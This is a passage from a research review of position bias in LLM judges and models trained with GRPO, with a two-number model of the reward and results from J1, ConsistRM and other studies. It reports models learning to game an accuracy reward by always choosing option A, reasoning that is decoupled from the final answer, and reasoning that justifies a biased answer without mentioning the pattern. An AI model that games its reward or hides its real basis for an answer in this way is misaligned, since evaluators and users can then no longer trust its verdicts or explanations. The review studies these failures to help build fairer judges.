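Overriding doesn't explain all the errors either. After biased training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69% of the questions wrong. GPT-4.1-mini found correct working behind wrong answers on 29% of all questions, or 42% of the errors. After shuffled training, the same Llama model solved 82% of the problems. Unless both methods missed many cases of overriding, biased training had also made the working worse. This is plausible because accurate working earns no extra reward when "A" is always rewarded.

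The order of the training stages may have made the split easier to learn, because in the first two stages the model had to choose a letter before writing any reasoning. But the controls went through the same stages, and the numeric check showed almost no decoupling in most of them.

Training on final answers can weaken the link between reasoning and answer even without a planted shortcut. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only the outcome. They then cut the model's reasoning short at successive points and checked how likely its final answer already was. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence on the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about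 as well.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a milder mismatch between reasoning and answers in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos. GRPO lowered the share of answers that agreed with the model's own reasoning from 82.3% to 79.7% on one benchmark and from 85.2% to 81.3% on another. But it also made the answers less dependent on the order of the options. When Huang and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and shuffled the options, the model gave the same answer 49.8% of the time on the first benchmark, up from 31.4% before GRPO. The severe collapse in the GSM8K experiment therefore seems to come from the biased data, since GRPO on ordinary multiple-choice questions did not cause a similar one.

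### Questions from other subjects

The models also preferred A on questions unrelated to the training. Mishra and colleagues gave them 50 questions from MMLU, ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72% to 80% of them after biased training, depending on the run, and on 24% to 32% after shuffled training. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B chose A on 82%, compared with 34% for the control. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates or for comparing subjects, but the 24-answer difference between Qwen2.5-3B and its control is far more than chance would produce.

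In another test, the models chose between two careers, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. Each model answered 50 times. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing 4% of the time before training and 84% after biased training. When the options were swapped, it never chose killing, so it had learned to prefer option A, not violence. In one answer, it picked the violent career and then called it morally reprehensible. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-3B, at 26%, and close to zero in most of the larger models.

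Neither test shows whether the models had learned position bias or label bias. The first option was always labelled "A" during training, and the career test reordered the options but kept the letters in the same order. A test that listed option D first and A last would have separated the two biases.

### Retraining on shuffled options

Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more GRPO steps on the shuffled version, with the same reward. Decoupling in Qwen2.5-3B fell below 1% by both methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numeric rate fell from 15.6% to 1.2%, though the rate measured with GPT-4.1-mini was still 11.1%. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only partly, with rates of 17.8% and 25.4% and large differences between runs.

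The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain part of this unevenness. If the correct answer is C and every sampled output is A, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question. With eight outputs per question, a model that picks A 99% of the time, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did, would produce a different letter in only about 8% of groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, which picked A 94% of the time, it would be about 39%. (These estimates assume the rate is the same on every question, which it won't be.) A deeply biased model could therefore need many more steps than a moderately biased one, and 200 steps may have been too few.

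Models that recovered on maths did not always recover on other tasks. Llama 3.2 3B had a numeric decoupling rate of 0.7% after retraining, lower than its control, but two of its runs still chose A on 76% and 72% of the MMLU questions. Two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 84% of them, no lower than before retraining. That model also still chose the violent career on 70% of tries when it was option A. The retraining data contained only maths problems, so a model could drop the habit on maths, keep it everywhere else and still earn its reward. A developer who checked only maths accuracy could wrongly conclude that retraining had fixed the model.

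### From problem solvers to judges

A pairwise judge rewarded only for accuracy could earn every reward by picking the first answer without reading either, if the better answer always came first in its training data. But developers have little reason to train a judge that way, since randomising the order is easy. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a judge of creative writing saw its training pairs in both orders, and reinforcement learning moved the rate at which it preferred the first answer towards the ideal of one half.

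The effect of a partial imbalance is less clear. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) warns that a model trained to label answers as right or wrong tends to favour whichever label is more common. Results from other tasks differ on how strong a pattern must be for a model to rely on it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze game, they placed the target within a region around one corner, and their agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

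Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions with web search and maths questions with Python. They added an irrelevant formatting instruction to some training questions and varied the share of those questions that were factual. When all of them were factual, adding the instruction to a maths problem after training raised the rate of pointless searches by 21.7 percentage points. When 80% were factual, the increase was 11.7 points, and at 70% it disappeared. Each condition had only one training run of 30 steps, so the apparent threshold may not hold even for this task, let alone for judges.

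Judging also has two possible answers instead of the maths test's four, so lucky guesses are more common, and an accuracy-only reward reinforces all of them. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Guesses then produce 27% of its right answers with four options and 43% with two, according to Wang, Basu and colleagues' formula.

The models in the GSM8K experiment were small, and the larger Qwen2.5 models were more resistant, which gives some reason to expect less trouble at larger scales. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models' existing preferences between option positions shrink with size and with step-by-step reasoning. But the Llama 3.1 8B result is a reason not to rely on size, and even a strong judge will be unsure about close pairs, where a shortcut would help most.

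The split between reasoning and answer probably carries over least well to judges. A maths problem has a definite result that the model can reach and then ignore, while a critique usually argues for one of the answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge. Wrong verdicts almost never came with a sound critique. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which the answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". The models then wrote reasoning that justified "A" without mentioning the pattern. If a judge does the same, checking that its critique supports its verdict won't expose the bias, but swapping the order of the answers could.

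## Judges trained on accuracy alone

If the better answer comes first in half of a judge's training pairs, the judge can't earn full reward by always answering "A", but it may keep a position bias it already had. The two-number model predicts when an accuracy-only reward weakens that bias and when it strengthens it. The calculation below illustrates the model and is not a published result.

### How the reward acts on the position term

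Suppose both orders are equally common in training. Expected accuracy on a pair is then

J = ½[s(q + b) + s(q − b)]

Training for accuracy moves b in whichever direction raises J. The slope gives that direction:

dJ/db = ½[s′(q + b) − s′(q − b)]

Here s′(x) = s(x)(1 − s(x)) is the steepness of the logistic curve. It peaks at 0.25 when x is zero and falls off equally on both sides. If b and q are both positive, q + b is further from zero than q − b, so the first term is smaller and the slope is negative. If q is zero, the two terms cancel. If q is negative and b is positive, the slope is positive.

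These are the values for a judge that leans towards the first answer with b = 1:

| Content preference q | Right when better answer is first | Right when better answer is second | Accuracy J | Slope in b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 93% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | −0.07 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0 |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 31% | +0.07 |

When q is 1, a weaker lean slightly lowers the judge's accuracy in the order where it is already right 88% of the time, but raises accuracy by more in the other order. When q is −1, the judge prefers the worse answer and is right 31% of the time, whereas always picking the first answer would make it right half the time. An accuracy-only reward therefore weakens the lean on pairs where the judge's content preference is right, strengthens it where that preference is wrong, and has no effect where the judge has no content preference.

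GRPO doesn't follow this slope exactly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, that turns the slope into ½[√s′(q + b) − √s′(q − b)]. The signs stay the same, but easy pairs count for more. At b = 1 the slope is about −0.10 for q = 3 and −0.09 for q = 1. (In small groups this may not hold, since easy pairs often produce only right verdicts.)

If the judge has roughly the same lean on every pair, the average slope over the training set determines whether that lean grows or shrinks. Suppose q is 1 on 70% of the pairs and −1 on the other 30%. At b = 1 the slopes average −0.03, so the lean shrinks. Most usable judges are right more often than wrong, so balanced training data should weaken position bias overall. The effect weakens as the pairs get harder, and it disappears when the judge is wrong about as often as it is right.

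The reward also raises q, usually faster than it lowers b. At q = b = 1, the slope in q is 0.18, more than twice as steep as the slope in b. A higher q reduces flips even if b doesn't change. If q rises from 1 to 2 while b stays at 1, two independent verdicts, one in each order, agree 71% of the time instead of 50%. An increase in consistency after training is therefore weak evidence that b has fallen. Showing that b has fallen would require measuring the judge's log-odds in both orders, before and after training.

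### When one order is more common

If the better answer comes first in just 60% of training pairs, accuracy becomes 0.6 s(q + b) + 0.4 s(q − b), and its slope at b = 0 is 0.2 × s′(q). This slope is positive for every q, so even an unbiased judge that understands the pairs starts to lean towards the first answer.

How far the lean grows depends on q. For q = 1, accuracy peaks at a lean of b ≈ 0.44. For q = 0, accuracy has no peak, because a judge that can't tell the answers apart does best by always picking the first, which is right 60% of the time. The maths models that learned to pick option A were trained on the extreme case, where the right answer always came first.

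To interpret a trained judge's position bias, we need to know how its developers ordered the training pairs and what its scores were before training. An audit of the finished judge can measure the bias but can't show that training caused it.

### Audits of finished judges

Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured the consistency of 11 judges on three easier benchmarks and on harder reasoning pairs from JudgeBench. The easier benchmarks covered helpfulness and safety, long-form answers, and summaries. Consistency fell as the tasks got harder, including for judges trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to make judges robust when they evaluate reasoning.

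The two-number model predicts the same decline for any judge with a lean, however its developers trained it, because q is smaller on harder pairs. The audit also has no scores from before training, so it shows that the reward failed to remove the problem but not that the reward made it worse.

A comparison within the same study gives better evidence of what an accuracy reward might favour. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 hard pairs built by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, two judges with 32 billion parameters had nearly the same consistent accuracy. RM-R1-32B, trained first on critiques from DeepSeek-R1 and then with GRPO, scored 46.4%. CompassJudger-32B, trained by imitation without reinforcement learning, scored 46.5%. But RM-R1 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 34% of the pairs, compared with 26% for CompassJudger. A judge that flips on a pair is right in one of the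 two orders, so ordinary accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, which is about 63% for RM-R1 and 59% for CompassJudger.

The judge trained on single verdicts was more accurate on them but changed its verdict more often when the order of the answers was swapped. CompassJudger was wrong in both orders on 28% of pairs, against 20% for the other judge, so its higher consistency comes partly from repeating the same mistakes. The two judges also differ in their starting models and training data, either of which could explain the gap.

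The largest order effect in a judge of this kind comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They built Rubric-ARM, a judge that compares two answers against a list of criteria written for the prompt. They tested it and four other judges on six benchmarks, with the answers in their original order, in reverse order and in a random mixture of the two. The table gives the difference between each judge's highest and lowest accuracy over the three runs, in percentage points.

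| Judge | Average over six benchmarks | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RRM-7B | 22.1 | 46.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5-Instruct | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 | 1.8 |

RRM-7B, a judge that reasons at length before its verdict, produced the largest difference between the two answer orders on PPE-IFEval, a test of whether answers follow instructions. It scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, so at least 46% of its verdicts changed with the order. Its scores on IFBench, another instruction-following test, were similar, at 74.2% and 30.2%.

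If the better answer always has the same place in the original PPE-IFEval order, these scores imply a position term with a magnitude of about 1.0 and a content preference of only 0.14. RRM-7B could hardly tell which answer was better, averaging 53% accuracy over the two orders. On RewardBench's chat pairs, it averaged 78%, and its accuracy differed by 8 points between the orders. This fits the prediction that an accuracy reward does little to reduce position bias on pairs where the judge is guessing. It doesn't confirm it, because Xu, Liu and colleagues give no scores for RRM-7B before training and don't report how its developers ordered the training pairs. Their RM-R1 results lack the same information.

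Reversing a dataset can also fail to reveal a bias if the original order puts the better answer first about half the time. The reversed order then does too, and even a strongly biased judge scores about the same on both. PPE-IFEval and IFBench can't be balanced in this way, because reversing them clearly revealed RRM-7B's bias. RM-R1's small differences on them, between 1.4 and 7.4 points, are therefore good evidence that it had little overall preference for either position there. Its accuracy was mostly in the low fifties, so a judge can be close to guessing without favouring one position.

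RM-R1 has only a small overall lean toward one position, but its judgments are still often inconsistent. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the 7-billion-parameter version built on a DeepSeek-distilled model was consistent on only 48% of pairs, although malformed outputs probably explain some of the inconsistency. The 14-billion-parameter version, which didn't have the problem with malformed outputs, was consistent on 66%.

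Rubric-ARM's result is the most encouraging in the table, since its judge also trained on accuracy and format alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of the answers during training and say this greatly helps reduce position bias. They didn't train a version without shuffling, so the audit can't confirm their claim. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge trained only by imitation, already had a small difference of 2.5 points. Part of Rubric-ARM's remaining 1.3-point difference is probably noise, because the judge samples its verdicts and the measure takes the widest gap among three runs.

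### Judges tested before and after training

Xu, Zhou and colleagues also ran a controlled test, training copies of CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths and reading-comprehension problems. The better answer was labelled "A" in half the pairs. They trained one copy with plain GRPO, rewarding accuracy and format. For two others, they used critiques written by Llama-3.1-70B. They trained one to imitate the correct critiques, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other to favour correct critiques over incorrect ones, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

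The table shows results on ReasoningJudgeBench. Xu, Zhou and colleagues report consistency and consistent accuracy. The other figures can be calculated from those two if every output contained a verdict.

| CompassJudger-7B | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
| After SFT | 33.0% | 24.1% | 42.9% | 54.4% |
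| After DPO | 38.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 54.0% |
| After GRPO | 41.3% | 34.2% | 24.5% | 53.6% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed under any method, while the flip rate ranged from 24.5% to 42.9%. GRPO removed about seven flips per hundred pairs. The judge now got roughly half of those seven pairs right in both orders and half wrong in both. On JudgeBench, GRPO raised consistency from 68.9% to 73.4%, and ordinary accuracy again rose by less than a percentage point.

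The two-number model may explain why a reward for accuracy improved consistency but left accuracy almost unchanged. The training pairs were probably easier than the test pairs, so the reward could reduce b on pairs where q was positive. If the smaller b carried over to the benchmark, where the judge preferred the worse answer nearly as often as the better one, some flips would become consistently correct verdicts and about as many would become consistent errors. Training may instead have strengthened the judge's preferences in both directions without changing b. The direction of the flips before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations, but Xu, Zhou and colleagues don't report it.

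Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, found a smaller improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on human preference labels from HelpSteer3. Consistent accuracy, averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, rose from 59.9% to 61.3%. They call this a limited improvement in position bias and suggest, without testing it, that the model learns shallow links between prompts and answers on hard examples.

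Even 1.4 points may overstate how much training reduced position bias. On RewardBench, consistent accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 78.6% to 80.0%. If the ordinary figures weight both orders about equally, the flip rate fell only from 17.8% to 17.2%, and most of the gain in consistent accuracy came from judging more pairs correctly.

Liang and colleagues don't state how they ordered the answers in training. They removed every pair that the untrained model judged correctly in all eight sampled outputs, and such a filter can unbalance a dataset if it tests each pair in only one order. A judge with q = 2 and b = 1 gets all eight right 68% of the time when the better answer comes first, but only 8% of the time when it comes second. If the two orders were equally common before the filter, the better answer would come first in 26% of the remaining pairs. Training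 on those pairs would lower b, and could make it negative, so that the judge favours the second answer.

The ConsistRM method itself replaces human labels with the judge's own verdicts:

1. Sample eight critiques and verdicts for a pair.
2. Average the verdicts, counted as −1 or 1, and add the average of the labels that the pair received in earlier rounds. The sign of the total is the new label.
3. Reward a verdict with 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
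4. Add 0.1 for matching verdicts whose critiques most resemble the others in the group.

This reward compares repeated samples and never the two orders of a pair, so despite its name it is not a consistency reward in the sense used here. In the two-number model, it could even entrench a bias. If b is larger than q, the judge usually picks the first answer in either order, and rewarding it for matching its own majority verdict reinforces that choice.

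In the experiments, however, ConsistRM raised Qwen3-4B's average consistent accuracy by 5.3 points, to 65.2%. Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench was 80.3%, about the same as after GRPO on human labels, so the flip rate there fell to roughly 12%. The bonus for similar critiques seems to have helped this model, since its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 56.1% with the bonus and 52.0% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the bonus added less than a point. Liang and colleagues don't test why agreement between samples should make a judge less sensitive to order.

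Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains in a third before-and-after test, reported in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary preference pairs, first to imitate a small number of GPT-4o's critiques and then with GRPO, rewarding accuracy and format. Consistent accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.4% on RewardBench and from 45.8% to 61.8% on RM-Bench, another test of judges. On the RMB benchmark, it rose by only 2.3 points.

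All three studies report consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, so we can compare their results for accuracy-only training:

| Judge before training | Study | Order of training pairs | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompassJudger-7B | Xu, Zhou and colleagues | Balanced | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Liang and colleagues | Not stated | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Liang and colleagues | Not stated | 54.3% | 55.4% |
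| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhou, Huang and colleagues | Not stated | 37.1% | 53.4% |

JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the first three gains amount to about ten, four and four pairs, which could be chance. The fourth gain, for Qwen2.5-7B, is 57 pairs. That model started far behind the others and ended level with them, which suggests this kind of training helps a weak judge catch up but adds little to a competent one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues don't report ordinary accuracy on JudgeBench, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from fewer flips.

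Reinforcement learning for accuracy did not make a judge less robust to order in any of these tests, on the reported measures. Plain GRPO also improved consistency much more than post-hoc corrections did in an experiment that compared them on the same judges. That is the strongest evidence that accuracy-only training does not generally worsen position bias.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a judge to imitate examples, has produced worse results. It lowered consistent accuracy on JudgeBench by about six points for both CompassJudger-7B and Qwen3-4B, and by 2.6 points for Qwen3-8B, though a brief round of SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about four points in an experiment by Zhou, Huang and colleagues.

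These results don't rule out the harmful cases in the two-number model. None of the three studies varied how often the better answer came first, so they don't test the prediction for a 60% imbalance. They also report averages over whole benchmarks, so a position bias that shrank on pairs the judge judged correctly and grew on pairs it misjudged could look like a modest overall improvement.

### The effect of the format reward

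Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the format term in an accuracy-only reward. Their judge was trained partly on pairs designed to expose biases, including pairs with the better answer in second place. Starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, they ran GRPO with and without a half-point penalty for badly formatted output. By their measure, bias was 10.8% with the penalty and 13.6% without it.

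The measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the researchers introduce a bias, for example by adding false citations to the worse answer. It combines 12 biases, including length, tone, flattery, gender and race, and weights each by its number of test items. Position accounts for 500 of the 4,504 items, so its own rate would have had to rise by about 25 points to cause the whole 2.8-point rise. Zhou, Huang and colleagues don't report position bias separately for the trained judges, so it could also have stayed the same or fallen.

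The position items also detect only a bias toward the first answer. Each pair appears with the better answer first and then with the order reversed, and the measure counts verdicts that change from right to wrong. A judge that favours the second answer tends to change from wrong to right, so it scores well however strong its bias. This matters for a judge trained on extra pairs with the better answer second, since those could have taught it to favour that position.

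The results for consistent accuracy are also inconclusive. Without the format penalty, it fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on JudgeBench and from 79.7% to 77.9% on RewardBench, but rose by 2.7 points on RMB and 1.6 on RM-Bench. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that, without the penalty, GRPO tends to bypass the reasoning and reinforce the final decision more directly. They don't measure whether the reasoning got shorter or had less influence on the verdict.

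Xu, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on Rubric-ARM. Removing the format reward lowered its average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.6%, with the largest drop on a test of precise instruction-following. They didn't repeat their order audit on that version.

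## Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders

An accuracy-only reward treats the two orders of a pair as separate questions. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter rule, rewarding the judge only if it picks the better answer in both orders. The paper came from Meta and appeared at ICLR in 2026.

The training set has 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers and needs no human labels. For 17,000 of the pairs, a language model slightly altered a request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and answered the altered version. That answer became the worse one in the pair. For example, one request describes three objects in a line and asks whether the arrangement is possible. It is impossible, but the altered request describes a possible arrangement, so the worse answer concludes "possible" from sensible reasoning about the wrong puzzle. The other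 5,000 pairs come from maths problems, where the worse answer is a solution with the wrong result.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on these pairs with GRPO, sampling five outputs per prompt. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch, which let them check one verdict against the other. They compared the usual accuracy reward with a both-orders reward, which is 1 if the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise.

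### Why the stricter reward acts on the position term

*J1* gives no derivation, but the two-number model shows how the rewards differ. If the two verdicts are independent draws, the chance of being right twice is

P = s(q + b) × s(q − b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2q) + exp(−q) × [exp(b) + exp(−b)])

The position term b appears only in the square brackets, and their contents grow as b moves away from zero in either direction. So P falls as the lean grows, whatever the value of q. The accuracy reward falls as the lean grows only where the judge's content preference is right.

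These are the values for a judge that leans towards the first answer with b = 1:

| Content preference q | Right twice if b were 0 | Right twice with b = 1 | Slope in b, both-orders reward | Slope in b, accuracy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 91% | 86% | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 0 | 25% | 20% | −0.09 | 0 |
| −1 | 7% | 6% | −0.02 | +0.07 |

The biggest change is on pairs where the judge is guessing. The accuracy reward has no effect on the lean there, while the both-orders reward weakens it about as strongly as on easy pairs. Where the judge prefers the worse answer, the both-orders reward still weakens the lean, but only slightly, because the judge is rarely right in both orders. If q is 1 on 70% of the pairs and −1 on the rest, the average slope is −0.12, about four times as steep as under the accuracy reward.

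Under the both-orders reward, an uneven dataset can't teach the judge to favour one place, since every pair counts in both orders.

But a judge can also raise this reward without getting better at judging. Suppose it can't tell which of two answers is better. If it always picks the first, it is never right twice, and if it guesses at random, it is right twice a quarter of the time. If it always picks the longer answer, and length has nothing to do with quality, it is right twice on half the pairs. All three habits give 50% ordinary accuracy. The both-orders reward therefore favours any firm rule based on content, including an arbitrary one. (A reward for mere agreement, like the one added in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), would go further and pay for the consistent errors too.)

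### Turning a pair of verdicts into single rewards

*The Art of Interrogation* (2026), which applies consistency checks to spatial reasoning, points out that GRPO needs a reward for each output, but a consistency check scores two outputs together. With five outputs in each order, there are 25 ways to pair one from each, and Whitehouse and colleagues don't specify which pairs they used.

How training pairs the outputs from the two orders could matter a great deal. One option is to match them one to one. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second. A correct verdict in the harder order then earns the reward 95% of the time, because its partner in the easier order is nearly always right. A correct verdict in the easier order earns it only 40% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on the order in which the judge does worse, which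 reduces its bias toward the first answer.

Another option is to reward each correct output with the fraction of outputs in the other order that are also correct. This seems less noisy, but standard GRPO would remove most of the effect. If two of the five outputs in the other order are correct, every correct output in the group gets 0.4 instead of 1. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels that factor, so the advantages are the same as under the accuracy reward. The only exception is when all the outputs in the other order are wrong, because every output in the group then gets zero and the judge learns nothing from it.

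### Four versions of one judge

The main evidence is a comparison of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One is untrained. Two were trained with the accuracy reward, one on each pair of answers in a single random order and the other on each pair in both orders. The fourth was trained on both orders with the both-orders reward. Whitehouse and colleagues tested all four on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, such as maths, science and coding problems.

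| Version | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, flips | PPE, consistent accuracy | PPE, flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 32.3 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order | 36.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 42.0 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both-orders reward | 45.4 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement came before the both-orders reward was added. On PPE, showing the judge both orders instead of one did not change the number of flips, but adding the both-orders reward then removed about eight flips per hundred pairs.

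The PPE result deserves more weight, because the last step on JudgeBench, from 42.0% to 45.4%, amounts to only 12 pairs. Another experiment in *J1* suggests that a change of this size could easily happen by chance. Whitehouse and colleagues retrained the both-orders version with a negative reward instead of zero for wrong verdicts. Under GRPO this should not change the advantages, at least if unreadable outputs count as wrong. Yet consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. Accuracy on the whole PPE benchmark, which also includes human preference pairs, moved by only 0.2 points.

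The two-number model fits the PPE pattern fairly well. A random order is already balanced on average, so including the reverse order adds little to an accuracy reward. An 8-billion-parameter judge that is right 58% of the time is also close to guessing on many pairs, and on those pairs only the both-orders reward affects its lean toward one position.

However, the stricter reward didn't make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones on PPE. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy was 58.8% with the accuracy reward and 58.3% with the both-orders reward. The share of pairs on which the judge was right in exactly one order fell from about 39% to 29%. Per hundred pairs, it now got about five more right in both orders and about six more wrong in both. This is what one would expect if the judge had learned to settle doubtful pairs by some feature of the answers unrelated to correctness.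 *J1* doesn't examine what that feature might be.

The judge also remained position-biased on JudgeBench. The untrained model scored 67.4% in the original order and 42.3% in the reverse. After training with the both-orders reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%, so the bias had shrunk and changed direction. These scores imply that the judge was right only in the reverse order on 67 pairs and only in the original order on 24, a split too uneven to be explained by chance. The version trained on both orders for accuracy had a gap of about the same size, in the same direction as the untrained model's. The PPE scores can't show whether any bias remained on that benchmark, because its pairs come in a random order.

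It is also unclear whether the both-orders reward replaced the accuracy reward or came on top of it, since Whitehouse and colleagues write of "adding" it. If the judge earned both rewards, the slopes in the earlier table add together. The combined reward would still weaken the lean where the judge is guessing but strengthen it where q is −1.

*J1*'s best-known judges seem not to use the stricter reward. The main 8B judge has the same scores as the version trained on both orders for accuracy, and the larger judges were probably trained the same way. The 70B judge still changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs when the answers were swapped, and the 32B judge on 14.5%. These results show how much order dependence can remain despite balanced data and a good base model, but not how much would have remained with the both-orders reward at these sizes.

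The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of reward. Even after training with the both-orders reward, Llama-3.1-8B had lower consistent accuracy on JudgeBench than the untrained Qwen3-4B, a smaller and newer model that Liang and colleagues tested.

### Scoring each answer alone

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges, which avoid the problem of order between answers. The difficulty is that preference pairs don't record how good each answer is, only which is better. They handled it like this:

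1. Split each pair into two prompts, each with the question and one answer.
2. Have the judge reason about each answer separately and give it a score from 0 to 10, to one decimal place.
3. Compare the two scores. If the better answer has the higher one, the judge earns a reward of 1.

*J1* counts a tie, where two answers get the same score, as an error. The table compares the two kinds of judge on PPE Correctness. "Multitask" is a single model trained in both formats. The pairwise accuracy is the average of the two orders, and the last column adds half the ties to the pointwise accuracy, as if a coin toss had settled them.

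| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Pairwise consistent accuracy | Pairwise flips | Pointwise accuracy | Pointwise ties | Pointwise accuracy, ties split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen-32B, multitask | 76.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judges score higher on consistent accuracy and pairwise judges score higher when each pair appears in one random order. The second comparison is unfair to the pointwise judges. A pairwise judge must always choose, so it gets about half its doubtful pairs right by chance, while a pointwise judge gets no credit for a tie. If ties receive half credit, the two formats differ by no more than about 1.5 points on all three models, and the pointwise version of Qwen-32B scores higher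 than the pairwise one.

Repeated sampling breaks most ties. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per answer, the 70B pointwise judge rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the 70B pairwise judge only from 72.9% to 73.7%. (The five subject scores behind the 74.8% average 77.8%, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.) The pointwise method needs twice as many calls here because it scores each answer separately, but its number of calls grows more slowly as candidates are added.

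Ties are also easier to handle than flips. An evaluator sees a tie immediately and can ask for more samples, but can't tell from a verdict in one order whether it would flip in the other.

A pointwise judge cannot compare the two answers side by side. The multitask model's scores for the better and worse answers were further apart when it saw both together. Two solutions may look equally convincing until the judge notices that they reach different results, and a judge that sees only one solution has to find the error without that clue. Training in both formats seems to help with this. The multitask model did better than the separately trained 32B judges in each format, although its pairwise version changed its verdict slightly more often when the answers were swapped.

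Scoring each answer alone doesn't give a judge an ability it lacks. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on correct and incorrect formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in writing such proofs, picked the correct one 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. In the two-number model, that is a large position bias (b of about 2.6) and little ability to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones (q of only 0.35). DeepSeek-Prover got 9.4% of pairs right in both orders and only 13.7% right when it scored each proof alone.

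Training a pointwise judge from pairs can also distort its scores. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained such a judge on generated and edited images, first using a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model. This reward keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, even after the better image is ahead. As a result, the judge pushed good images towards the top of the scale and worse ones towards the bottom. This is harmless if the scores only pick a winner, but harmful if they serve as training rewards, because small differences in quality look large.

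To remedy this, they stopped increasing the reward once the gap reached a set margin. They sample several scores for each image and reward a score for the better image if it beats the worse image's average by that margin, and a score for the worse image if it falls below the better image's average by the same margin. *J1*'s reward has a similar ceiling because it depends only on which score is higher. A wide gap still makes random variation less likely to reverse the two scores, so some pressure towards extreme scores may remain.

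*J1* prompts its pointwise judge for a number without listing the possible scores, so it avoids the order effects that Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found in such lists.

### A consistency reward for judging images

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) adapted the idea to judges that compare responses containing images as well as text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on another model's reasoning and then trained it with GRPO. The judge first describes the images, then lists the claims each response makes, checks the claims against its descriptions, weighs the responses against a list of criteria and finally scores both.

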